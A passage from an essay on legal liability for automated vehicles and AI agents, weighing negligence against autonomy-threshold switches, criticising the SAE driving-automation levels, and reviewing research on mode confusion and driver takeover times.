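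A negligence rule that worked perfectly would do better than either, because anyone who skipped a worthwhile precaution would pay for the resulting accidents. A user who stopped checking would face £4,000 a year in expected damages to save £2,000, and a developer who stopped testing would face £5,000. Both would therefore take care, at a total cost of £5,000.

However, the total leaves out who bears the remaining loss. When the user and the developer are both careful and an accident happens anyway, neither has been negligent, so the injured bystander gets nothing. Under the sharp switch, one of them would have to compensate him. A legislature that cares about compensation may prefer the switch even if it costs more overall.

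### How expensive would fault have to be?

The £5,000 figure also leaves out the cost of finding out who was careless. Above the line, the switch is cheaper overall if that cost is more than £1,000 a year, the difference between £6,000 and £5,000. Below the line, it would have to be more than £2,000 a year.

These are large sums if the costs arise only after an accident. When both parties take care, there is a 1% chance of an accident each year, so £1,000 a year is £100,000 per accident, as much as the harm itself. The switch would also cause more accidents, because only one party takes care. If each claim above the line cost £5,000 to settle without arguing about fault, that would add £200 a year to the cost of the switch. Finding fault would then have to cost more than £120,000 per accident for the switch to be cheaper.

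Some of the costs of a negligence rule arise even without an accident. A developer may pay lawyers to review its designs, or keep detailed records in case it has to justify those designs years later. For a complicated product, such costs could exceed £1,000 a year for each user.

Mistakes by courts may matter more than legal fees. Suppose that careful people never pay but careless ones sometimes escape liability because the evidence is poor. In the example, a user who stops checking saves £2,000 and causes £4,000 in expected harm, but she pays for that harm only if a court finds her at fault. She will keep checking only if courts would find her at fault more than half the time. If she stops and the developer continues testing, the total rises to £6,000, the same as under the switch, and society still pays for disputes about fault.

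The advantage of a negligence rule therefore depends on good evidence of what people did. A camera facing the driver can show whether she was watching the road. It is harder to prove that someone who approved an AI agent's plan had not read it properly.

### The incentive to stay just below the line

In the worked example, the developer pays nothing below the line and £6,000 a year above it. Two products that are about equally dangerous and differ only slightly in autonomy can therefore cost their developers very different amounts. A developer that can choose its own label has a strong reason to place its product just below the line.

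The developer might do this without changing the software, by describing the product as an assistant and telling the user to supervise it at all times. The user would then have to spend £2,000 on checking and pay for £5,000 in expected harm. The developer would save £6,000 by imposing £7,000 of costs on its customer. This is a serious weakness in any law that relies on SAE levels, which manufacturers assign to their own products. An official who decides which products cross the threshold can prevent some of this, but a manufacturer might still avoid applying for approval.

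The same incentive can be useful if developers respond by changing their products. Interface suggests that if the law held the most autonomous agents to a higher standard of care, developers might favour agents with explicit control points, such as requiring the user to approve payments. Real control would make the user's care more effective. But once an agent is below the threshold, its developer also has less reason to test it. In the example, the change would save money overall only if the user's checking cut the chance of harm from 5% to less than 4%, which would not happen if users approved payments without reading them.

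Economists reply to the worry about labelling that a buyer who understands she will be liable should demand a lower price. In the example, an identical product above the line would save her £7,000 a year, so she should be willing to pay up to that much more for it. The developer needs only £6,000 to cover its extra costs. If it charged £6,500 more and accepted liability, both would be £500 better off. Informed buyers would therefore encourage developers to put their products above the line.

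Such buyers would also weaken the case for having a switch, because they could use prices to correct much of what the liability rule got wrong. A well-informed user who was liable below the line would pay the developer £2,000 for more testing, because it would reduce her expected damages from £5,000 to £1,000. She would still check the system herself, and the total cost would fall to £5,000 even though the law placed the whole loss on her.

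Shavell reaches the more radical conclusion that, when fully autonomous cars collide with one another, strict manufacturer liability gives buyers no more reason to pay for safety than no liability does. In his model, buyers know how safe each car is, and an accident causes $25,000 of harm to the owner of each of the two cars. Without liability, each owner bears her own $25,000 loss and is willing to pay for a car that reduces it. Under strict manufacturer liability, the other car's manufacturer compensates her for that loss, but her own car's price includes the harm it is expected to do to others. Either way, an accident effectively costs her $25,000, although it costs the two owners $50,000 in total.

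This gap can stop people from buying safer cars. In one of Shavell's examples, spending another $1,000 on safety would prevent $1,250 of expected harm but save the buyer only $625. She would not buy the safer car under either rule, so making the manufacturer strictly liable would not improve safety. Shavell proposes making the owner or manufacturer pay damages to the state instead of the victim. Each owner would then bear her own loss as well as the cost of the harm to the other car, which would give her the right incentive to buy a safer car. Victims would rely on their own insurance.

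Shavell's result should not be applied directly to the man on the motorway, because everyone who suffers harm in the model also owns a car. Car buyers in the model therefore have some reason to care about accidents even without liability. A pedestrian's injuries would not affect what buyers were willing to pay unless the law made somebody pay for them. Liability therefore does more to protect pedestrians than the model implies, although if buyers were informed, it would still matter less whether the user or the developer was liable.

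Shavell considers it reasonable to assume that buyers are well informed when a type of vehicle sells in large numbers and independent bodies evaluate it. The assumption is less likely to hold for newer or more specialised products. A buyer can see the price, but has to guess what her future liability will cost. Suppose the user in the worked example thinks her checking will reduce the chance of harm to 3%, when it will actually reduce it only to 5%. She expects to spend £5,000 a year on care and damages below the line, so she sees no reason to pay another £6,000 for the product above it, and her mistake makes the developer's label profitable.

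The reply also fails when the user could not pay the damages. Suppose she has only £20,000 and no insurance. If she takes no care, she has a 10% chance each year of losing everything she has, an expected loss of £2,000. If she takes care, she spends £2,000 on checking and still has a 5% chance of losing £20,000, so her expected cost is £3,000. She therefore stops checking, and the total expected cost rises to £10,000, of which £8,000 falls on victims. She would willingly buy the product below the line even if she understood the risks perfectly. Compulsory insurance can solve this problem for cars, provided premiums reflect the risk, but someone who uses an AI agent may have no such cover.

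The person who chooses a product is sometimes not the one liable for using it. For example, an employee who has to use her company's software has little influence over its price. If the law held her personally liable, her employer would have less reason to pay more for a product above the autonomy threshold.

Switching liability to developers at an autonomy threshold matters most when buyers cannot judge the risks themselves, but those are also the buyers to whom a developer can most easily sell a product labelled just below the threshold.

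### Careless users above the line

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences. In the example, a user above the line who doesn't check the system saves £2,000 but adds £3,000 to the expected harm. Interface warns that users might deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly because they believe they won't have to pay for any damage. It concludes that the law should leave neither users nor developers "fully off the hook".

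Moral hazard may be worse for AI agents than for self-driving cars. Someone riding in a self-driving car still has a reason to care whether it is safe, because she could be hurt in a crash. Someone who asks an agent to send a thousand emails may suffer nothing if the emails harm the people who receive them.

A developer could pay users to take care. If the user in the example checked the system, the developer's expected damages would fall by £3,000 a year, so it could offer her a £2,500 discount in return. Both would be £500 better off, and the total cost would fall to £5,000. But the developer would need to monitor whether she was checking, and many customers might object to that.

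Liability also affects how much people use a system. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) explains that a negligence rule gives people a reason to be careful but not to do less of a risky activity. A careful driver does not have to pay for accidents that happen despite her care, so she may make trips that are worth less to her than their expected harm.

Making the developer strictly liable solves this problem only if users bear the cost in proportion to how much they use the product. In his later paper, Shavell gives the example of a car owner whose extra 1,000 miles add $375 to the manufacturer's expected liability. If the manufacturer has already added a fixed amount to the price of the car, she will drive those miles even if they are worth only $100 to her. He expects manufacturers to charge by the mile instead. A flat monthly subscription to an AI agent would have the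 same drawback as the fixed price, while a charge for each task would give users some reason to limit risky use.

Another option is to keep the user liable for her own carelessness. *Liability for Robots*, a paper on the economics of automated technology, favours making manufacturers liable for accidents that happen when nobody has been negligent. The paper predicts that this would encourage safety research and influence how much people use robots. Such a rule combines a line with a standard, so it gives up some of the savings from never investigating fault.

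Moral hazard matters less if the user's care would have achieved little. The law commissions doubted that people could monitor a self-driving car well. Suppose that checking a well-tested system cost £2,000 and reduced the chance of harm only from 4% to 3%, preventing £1,000 of expected harm. The user ought then to stop checking. Testing by the developer alone would be cheapest, and a sharp switch would produce that outcome without any dispute about fault. Ideally, lawmakers would place the line where the user's care is no longer worth its cost.

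### Putting the line in the wrong place

That point will differ between products, so any single autonomy threshold will be wrong for some of them. If the threshold is too low, developers will pay for harm that users could have prevented at lower cost, and if it is too high, the reverse will happen.

Suppose there are 1,000 systems like the one in the worked example, where the total cost is £1,000 a year lower if the developer is liable. A high threshold that leaves out 300 of them wastes £300,000 a year. A lower threshold would include those 300, but might also include 200 systems for which the user is the cheaper avoider by the same amount, which would waste £200,000 a year. The lower threshold is better overall, although it makes some developers pay when their users should.

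The size of the harm matters as well as the number of systems. If an accident involving one of those 200 systems cost £1 million instead of £100,000, placing the loss on the wrong party would waste £10,000 a year per system, or £2 million in total. The higher threshold would then be much better. Lawmakers may not know these figures when they choose a threshold, particularly if the technology is new and few accidents have happened.

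Courts applying a standard also make mistakes, but companies may find them hard to predict. If a legislature puts a threshold in the wrong place, developers can see the mistake in advance and design and label their products to take advantage of it. A misplaced threshold can also last longer than a court's mistake. As systems improve, the point at which users' care stops being worthwhile may move, and the legislature then has to amend the threshold, while a court applying a standard can take the new facts into account in its next case.

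Lawmakers can reduce these errors by writing a more detailed rule. Kaplow emphasises that the amount of detail in a law is a separate question from whether lawmakers decide its content in advance. A threshold could, for example, depend on the level of autonomy, the size of the possible harm and whether the user has time to intervene. But each extra condition makes the rule harder to write and follow, and with enough of them the woman on the motorway would again need a lawyer to tell her whether she could read her email.

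## Are the driving-automation levels fit to carry liability?

Legislators can borrow an existing engineering scale instead of writing a detailed rule, and many have borrowed SAE International's driving-automation levels. J3016, the document that defines the levels, is a classification scheme. SAE calls it "a convention based upon reasoned agreement" and says that it imposes no requirements. A feature's level does not show whether the feature is safe or works well.

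SAE leaves the choice of level to the manufacturer. This is acceptable for engineers, who use the levels to describe what they are building. But a law that uses the levels to decide who is responsible gives the manufacturer's choice legal force.

### How the manufacturer chooses the level

According to SAE International, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A level reflects what the manufacturer intends the feature to do. The feature's design and the manufacturer's instructions together determine the user's role.

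Two carmakers could buy the same sensors and software from one supplier, so that either car can do all the driving in a motorway jam. The first maker tells drivers in its manual that they may look away until the car alerts them to take over, and labels the feature Level 3. The second tells drivers to watch the road throughout, and labels it Level 2. The second label appears to be as proper as the first, because SAE defines each level by the minimum a feature must be able to do and sets no maximum. A maker therefore can't label a feature above its abilities, but can label it below them.

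In Texas, the system becomes the legal operator at Level 3. If both cars sped there, the first driver would not be the operator but the second presumably would be, even though the same software was driving both cars.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, said in an interview with SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that a company that promised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably expose it. That should deter labels that are too high. But when a label is too low, customers get more than they were promised, so they have little to sue over, and competitors may prefer to copy the company rather than expose it.

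SAE classes a prototype feature as Level 4 if the manufacturer designs it for Level 4, even while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. A law that moved all responsibility to the developer at Level 4 would excuse the test driver, whose job is to prevent a crash. To check the label, a court would have to find out what the manufacturer intended, mostly from the manufacturer's own files.

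### Roles that people cannot perform

A manufacturer can also assign the human a job that people do badly. Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, objected in *Unsafe At Any Level* (Communications of the ACM, 2020) that the levels describe what the machine does and leave the human with the rest, an approach engineers call "leftover allocation". At Level 2, the human has to watch the road, judge when the feature is suitable and take over immediately when it is not.

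They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team whose partner has all the instructions. She knows only that her partner may stop at any moment without warning, that she must then finish the job at once, and that she will take the blame if the team fails.

Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up this kind of monitoring for long. Canellas and Haga add that the driver has almost nothing to do for long periods and then suddenly too much, and that her skills may fade from lack of use. They also cite Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978 and wrote forty years later that he had never intended them as a prescription for design. He wrote that the categories the American road-safety regulator had adopted from SAE, for example, did not suit their context.

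Much of this evidence comes from aviation, but there is little reason to expect ordinary drivers to be better monitors than trained pilots. The evidence counts more against asking people to supervise automation constantly than against SAE's levels, because a car that needs constant supervision would be just as hard to supervise if SAE had not assigned it a level.

The taxonomy does more harm when a law copies it. It makes sense for SAE to assign roles by design, since otherwise a feature's level would change whenever its user stopped paying attention. But a law that copies those roles turns the expectation that a user will perform them into a duty, and courts rarely excuse drivers because a duty was too hard. In *Nettleship v Weston*, the court held a learner to the standard of a competent driver, which she could at least expect to reach eventually, whereas a person supervising a Level 2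 car may get worse at supervising with practice.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* similarly argues, citing earlier research, that the legal treatment of Level 2 cars encourages people to blame the human operator even when she had little chance of preventing the crash. It adds that American regulators have focused on fully autonomous vehicles and neglected the Level 2 systems already in millions of cars.

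Canellas and Haga argue that designers share responsibility with drivers, because a designer can be liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer failed to take. In their view, nearly 70 years of research has established that link. If courts agree, the manufacturer may be liable alongside the driver even if the system is labeled Level 2. A statute could still bar victims' claims against the manufacturer by making the driver solely responsible below Level 3.

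A newer criticism concerns the moments when the roles change. *Toward AI standardization* (2025), which proposes a framework for collaboration between people and AI in vehicles, accepts that J3016 makes clear who is mainly responsible for controlling the car. But it finds that the taxonomy doesn't cover how the person and the system should work together in real time, for example when a car that has driven itself on the motorway returns control at the edge of a city. The gap is real, but a classification probably can't be expected to fill it, since the British Parliament needed a transition period and a careful-driver test to deal with the same handover.

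### What the bare minimum allows

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised the levels for what they leave out. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he argued that a car that did no more than meet SAE's definition of Level 2 or Level 3 would probably be unsafe.

SAE describes driver monitoring as useful at Level 2 but leaves it optional. Koopman thinks it is essential, because people supervise automation less well as it improves. Level 2 features also need not block their use in places they weren't designed for, whereas SAE expects features at Levels 3 and 4 to enforce their own limits. A car could therefore let its driver use a motorway feature on a street full of junctions, never check whether she was looking at the road, and still meet the definition of Level 2.

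In practice manufacturers do more than this. Wendling said in 2021 that every Level 2 system on the road had some form of driver monitoring. But the most common type sensed the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and some Tesla owners had defeated this type by hanging a weight on the wheel.

The difficulty at Level 3 is that the user may get little or no warning. Koopman points out that the user may have only a few seconds if the driving system fails, and none if the car has an "evident" mechanical failure. He doubts that a failure evident to an engineer is always evident to a motorist, because he has seen people drive with a flat tyre or with smoke pouring from the back of the car. If a wheel fell off in fast rush-hour traffic, a user watching a film might feel the thump, but the car would almost certainly hit another vehicle before she had taken the steering wheel and understood what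 was happening.

SAE's text requires a little more than this criticism suggests. If the driving system itself fails, it must ask the user to take over early enough for her to respond appropriately. Wendling went further, saying that a Level 3 vehicle must handle every safety-critical and time-critical situation before it hands over. But SAE does not define how early is early enough, and it accepts that a broken suspension part may not trigger a request. Koopman's criticism is strongest for failures like that. The British law commissions closed this gap by refusing to make users responsible for noticing burst tyres.

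He suggests three ways to make Level 3 safe. The manufacturer could monitor the user even while she doesn't have to drive. It could restrict the feature to conditions in which stopping in the lane is safe enough, and make sure the car detects every relevant failure and always stops. Or it could build a Level 4 system.

"Level 3" covers both a car that would stop safely if its user fainted and a car that would run into the vehicle in front. Whether this difference matters for liability depends on the rule that applies at Level 3 and above. If the manufacturer pays for every crash, the maker of the second car has a strong reason to improve it. If the law only releases the user from liability and leaves the victim to prove a defect, the second car's victims may lose a defendant and gain very little.

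### Level 2+ and the ladder

Carmakers and their suppliers often use "Level 2+" for features that do much of the driving but leave the human responsible. SAE does not recognise the term. Wendling said there are "no in-betweens", because the person in the driving seat either has to pay attention or does not. SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, on the grounds that they would blur the division of roles.

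*Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2024) proposes making "Level 2+" an official term. It would cover Level 2 features that can also take the car from one road to another through a junction or interchange, and regulators would treat these features like Level 3. The paper's main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

The driver's role is the same at Level 2 and Level 2+, but Koopman argues that it is much harder at Level 2+. If the car has turned correctly across oncoming traffic 100 times, its driver may not be ready when it pulls out in front of someone on the 101st turn. She cannot see what the car has detected, so she may not learn that it has missed an oncoming vehicle until the car has started to move.

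SAE's objection does not really answer this, since a division of roles can be clear and still be unsafe. Koopman's test also has an advantage over the levels, because anyone can see whether a car turns at junctions by itself. A manufacturer would have to remove that ability to avoid the test, and could not just rewrite the manual.

The test is still crude. Plain Level 2 features would fall below its threshold, even though they have driven cars under lorries crossing their path. The proposal also asks for closer regulation, not a transfer of liability, so the driver could be just as exposed to a claim as before.

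Koopman had drawn the same line more strictly in a 2022 essay, *What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?* He argued that a car able to turn at junctions without driver input was a prototype, which only trained test drivers should supervise. He accused Tesla of letting regulators believe it was selling Level 2 systems when it was giving ordinary owners test versions of Level 3 or 4. If he is right, owners took on a professional test driver's job, and the liability that goes with it, because the systems were labelled Level 2.

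The same essay criticises carmakers for talking as if they were climbing a ladder from Level 2 to 3 to 4. SAE agrees, since it treats the numbers as names and does not regard Level 4 as better or more sophisticated than Level 2. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE says it combined two separate matters in one scale for simplicity, the human's role and the conditions in which a feature works. An accurate description of most features has to give both.

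A law that applies at "Level 3 or above" treats the levels as a ranking. The human's role does shrink from one level to the next, and even SAE refers to a "step-wise progression" when describing how it adapted an earlier German scale. Ranking the levels therefore makes sense in a law about who was driving, but much less sense in a law about how dangerous a vehicle is or how much insurance it needs, because a Level 4 shuttle at walking pace may be far safer than a Level 2 car at motorway speed.

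### Where Level 3 ends and Level 4 begins

The border between Levels 3 and 4 looks clear at first, because a Level 3 feature relies on its user at least some of the time when something goes wrong, and a Level 4 feature never does. A Level 4 feature must always be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the journey cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 feature may manage this when there is an empty hard shoulder. But if there is anywhere it is designed to work where it cannot do so, such as a bridge with no shoulder, it remains at Level 3.

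A minimal risk condition can be a stop in the car's current lane. A Level 3 car may make the same stop if its user ignores a request to take over. In the Level 3 case, SAE calls the stop a "failure mitigation strategy", attributes it to the vehicle instead of the driving system, and places it outside the taxonomy. Some Level 2 cars also brake to a halt if the driver does not appear to be supervising.

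Suppose a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car reach the end of a traffic jam with their users asleep. Each car sounds a warning, waits, slows down and stops in the middle lane with its hazard lights flashing, so a driver who ran into the back of one could not tell which level it was. In the Level 4 car, the system has reached a minimal risk condition, and the sleeper was a passenger with no duty to wake up. In the Level 3 car, the system has carried out a failure mitigation strategy, and the sleeper has failed in her role.

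Koopman regards this distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 as hair-splitting, and thinks the international rules for automated lane-keeping in traffic jams depend on it. The British law commissions also noticed that a vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane. They refused to separate Level 3 from Level 4 and used their own test instead.

The problem is harder to avoid for legislators who draw their line between Levels 3 and 4. The Texas rule on traffic citations starts at Level 4, so whether it covers a car that always stops in its lane could depend on what the manufacturer calls the stop.

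SAE could reply that the two cars differ in what their makers promise. The maker of the Level 4 car accepts that the stop is adequate, while the maker of the Level 3 car expects the user to do something better. But whether a stop in lane is adequate depends on the traffic, the speed and the state of the car. It may be acceptable in a slow jam and very dangerous on a fast, open motorway. Somebody still has to judge how much risk is tolerable, and a bright-line rule was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

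Another odd result is that a car's level can depend on how a remote worker helps it. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the opposite lane. The car is at Level 3 if someone in a control room steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, but at Level 4 if that person sends it instructions and the car steers itself. The difference matters for deciding whether the remote worker drove carelessly, but it is less obvious why it should matter to a pedestrian the car hits, since the same company probably runs the car and employs the worker.

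Level 4 covers very different products. Koopman notes that one Level 4 car could pull over every kilometre and wait for a driver to get it moving again, while another could carry passengers around a city without ever needing a driver.

### Four modes in place of six levels

Koopman would rather describe cars by what their drivers have to do. In Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he called the levels "hopeless for general public education" because even journalists and regulators kept misunderstanding them. His alternative, in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), has four modes for ordinary use and a fifth for road tests. He also outlined when the human would be liable in each mode.

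| Mode | What the human does | Responsibility for dangerous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drives, with help from the car | The human, as in a conventional car |
| Supervised | Watches the road and takes over instantly if needed | The human, unless the danger was beyond a reasonable driver's capacity to intervene |
| Automated | Ignores the driving, but looks after passengers, cargo and what happens after a crash | Not the human |
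| Autonomous | Nothing | No human driver to blame |
| Road testing | Supervises a prototype, with special training | The testing organisation |

Level 3 belongs in the supervised mode in this scheme, because SAE's definition allows failures to which the user must react without notice. The most common legal line, between Levels 2 and 3, would therefore be too low. A user reading her email in a car that only just qualified for Level 3 would be neglecting her duty to supervise it. If the car could keep itself safe without her, it would be in automated mode and she could read. The British test uses much the same criterion and, like this scheme, leaves the user responsible for matters such as children's seat belts, which the SAE levels do not cover.

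Under these modes, a manufacturer could still choose the label that suits it, such as calling a car "supervised" when it needs no supervision. Koopman makes this harder by requiring a supervised car to monitor its driver effectively, and by treating a car that turns at junctions as beyond what an ordinary driver can safely supervise.

Koopman's rule for supervised driving is also less predictable than a rule based on levels. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable driver could have intervened in time, and might need expert evidence on how quickly people react. But drivers would no longer be liable for failing to intervene when it was impossible to do so. He has since worked out fuller liability rules with the legal scholar William Widen.

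### What a law can borrow

SAE's simplest defence is that it never meant the levels to allocate liability. Even the roles it assigns concern only the technical side of operating a vehicle. Yet SAE says that one purpose of standardising the levels is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations, and one of its guiding principles was that the document should be useful to lawyers. It took most of the levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute, whose 2013 report was titled *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*. It is therefore understandable that legislators thought the levels had something to do with law. The levels can help legislators specify which features a statute covers, but legislators still have to decide who should be liable for harm.

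A second defence is that a shared vocabulary is valuable even if imperfect. Wendling observed that people could not even have these arguments about J3016 without the framework it provided. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report marking the document's tenth anniversary, credits J3016 with giving engineers common terms and later with recognising the roles of humans.

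That benefit may not extend to the people whose liability is at stake. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a review of the taxonomy's development and critics, consider the levels useful for general categorisation. But they point out that the media and the public now discuss the levels too, while the taxonomy's language still takes no account of anyone outside the field. Wendling answered that J3016 is an engineering standard for people willing to read it closely, and that SAE had published a simpler chart for everyone else. But the chart's designers found no correct way to draw the task of noticing and responding to what happens on the road. That task separates Level 2 from Level 3, so it is the one a driver most needs to understand.

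Lawmakers can keep much of SAE's vocabulary without using its numbered levels. The international rules on lane-keeping systems do not mention the levels. Koopman approves of this omission and argues that no government should write the levels into its safety regulations. China's draft law defines an autonomous vehicle much as SAE defines an automated driving system, but does not assign it a level.

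Laws that borrow driving-automation terms still need to define them. SAE advises against "autonomous" and "self-driving", which people use inconsistently, and strongly discourages "control", partly because it has several meanings in law. The British Parliament used all three in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and had to define them.

New editions also complicate a statute that refers to J3016. Until 2021, SAE's category of vehicles designed to run without a driver on board included only Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition added Level 3 vehicles, provided that a remote user was ready to take over. The standards reseller Nimonik lists a further SAE edition, dated 20 September 2026, whose summary describes Level 5 as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. A project to revise the joint ISO and SAE version began in August 2023.

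If a statute defines the driving-automation levels by whichever edition of the standard is current, a committee of engineers can change who is liable by changing a definition. Fixing the edition prevents this, but manufacturers may eventually label their cars under one set of definitions while courts apply another.

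## Do people know which side of the line they are on?

A legal threshold, however it is defined, can guide the person in the driving seat only if she knows what her car is doing. An official register doesn't help her if she thinks the car is driving itself when it is only assisting her. This kind of mistaken belief about what an automated system is doing, or who is in control, is called mode confusion. Psychologists were studying it in aircraft long before carmakers sold automated features.

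### Mode errors in the cockpit

A device with several modes can respond to the same action in different ways, so someone who has lost track of the mode may do the wrong thing. Early research dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until their users acted. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this research was no longer adequate for airliners. They studied the flight management system, which can fly an aircraft from take-off to landing and gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

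Pilots had to work out the active mode from indications spread over several displays. The system could also change mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reached a programmed altitude. Pilots could therefore fail to step in because they did not realise they needed to.

In a 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Because it was so close, this also switched the aircraft into a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close he was and so had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

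They also tested twenty airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, thirteen did not realise that the automatic throttle was still controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Some pilots could describe the mode settings afterwards but had failed to use that knowledge when they needed it, so a handbook or a theory test may not prevent mode confusion in cars.

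Cars have fewer modes than airliners, but drivers have far less training than pilots. The woman's car steers and keeps its distance whether or not she has to supervise it, so the two modes may feel much the same to her.

### Four ways to be unprepared

Mode confusion is only one reason a driver may fail to act. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from complacency, which means relying too much on a system and monitoring it less. A driver is confused if she wrongly believes that the car is monitoring the road, and complacent if she knows that she has to watch but reads her email because the car has always coped before.

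She may also know that she is driving but not know there is a motorcycle beside her. Researchers would say she lacks situational awareness, which involves noticing what is around her, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Or she may be aware of everything and still steer badly because she is out of practice.

These failures can look alike in a car's records, which may show only that the system was off and nobody braked. But blame may depend on which failure occurred. Complacency seems like the driver's fault, although people are bad at supervising automation. Confusion may come from a display or product name that the manufacturer chose. Loss of awareness is a predictable result of a law that lets people stop watching the road, and loss of skill may be nobody's fault. A clear legal line can reduce confusion about the rules, but it doesn't restore awareness or skill.

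### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after a warning or hazard. UN Regulation 157, the international rule on automated lane-keeping, gives drivers at least ten seconds, which looks generous by comparison.

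However, the average is a poor guide to how long drivers need. Mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, perhaps because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A very short time may therefore reflect an emergency rather than a well-prepared driver.

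The experiments also tended to make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary use. People responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions. A motorist facing her first request to take over in months would probably be slower. The averages usually excluded anyone who never responded, because there was no time to record. Nearly all the studies used simulators, but this may not have made drivers look faster, since Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study in which drivers responded faster on real roads.

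Whether a ten-second limit is safe depends mostly on the slowest drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a skewed shape that often fits response times, about one handover in 80 would take longer than ten seconds. A commuter with one handover each way would then miss the deadline about once every eight weeks. This is a rough extrapolation from one experiment, but it shows how drivers can regularly miss a deadline even when their average time is well within it.

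Handovers may also happen more than once a journey. Bad weather, roadworks, tunnels and merging traffic can take a lane-keeping system outside the conditions it was designed for. Bazilinskyy and colleagues drove eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. They received a request to take over about every seven minutes. The experimenters issued some requests at random, so a real system might interrupt less often.

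Cars that do not have to meet the ten-second minimum may give much less warning. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who was waiting for the request instead of watching the road would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

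### Touching the wheel and driving the car

Takeover studies usually measure the time until the driver's first action. Liang and colleagues count the first deliberate action, which researchers commonly define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. Other studies accept less demanding responses. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* measured how long people took to press a "takeover" button. A driver could take any of these actions without knowing what was in the next lane.

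The best evidence of this gap comes from a British study for the Department for Transport, *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). Researchers put 97 people in driving simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each person took eight motorway drives. In most drives they did something else, such as reading a magazine, watching a film on a phone or pretending to eat popcorn. After two to four minutes, the car beeped and displayed a request to take over. They had up to 30 seconds to do so, and nobody had told them about the ten-second rule.

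Some took longer than ten seconds, sometimes because they were carefully putting things away. Others were quick but unprepared. Many left the film running while they drove, and some drove off still holding a pen. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants mostly looked at the road ahead and the speedometer, and rarely checked their mirrors.

The two simulators produced very different results for phones. In London, 12% of people playing Tetris on a handheld phone had stopped the game and put the phone away when they took over, compared with 83% at Loughborough. For a film on a phone in a cradle, the figures were 16% and 44%. At both sites, more than 90% put away a magazine.

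One possible explanation is how people took control. In London they only had to move the steering wheel or a pedal, but at Loughborough they had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then gave them control. Having to say they were ready may have prompted people to put the phone down first. The Loughborough group had only 24 people in this analysis, and the simulators differed in other ways, so somebody would need to test this explanation directly.

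Drivers can take longer to return their attention to the road than to put their hands back on the wheel. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research which found that drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. They may be able to hold a lane safely before then, but if they get only the ten-second minimum, many will become responsible for the car before their attention has fully returned to the road.

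Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend handover periods of between 5 and 15 seconds. In the studies they compared, drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to act, and the recommended period left them about another six seconds before the car reached its limit. The typical recommendation is therefore less than nine seconds, which is shorter than the UN minimum, although the most cautious recommendations are longer.

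These recommendations may be too short for someone who has been reading for half an hour. In the Delft University of Technology experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person took back control nine times, always between 30 and 60 seconds after the automated driving began. That design is good for comparing traffic conditions and tasks, but it provides little evidence about drivers who have had time to forget about the road.

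### What drivers believe

Surveys suggest that many people misunderstand their role even when they are not rushed. In 2018, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab gave 292 people definitions of six types of automation and asked what they would have to do with each: brake and accelerate, steer, monitor the surroundings, respond in an emergency, or none of these. Some saw SAE's terms and definitions, and others saw simpler ones the researchers had written.

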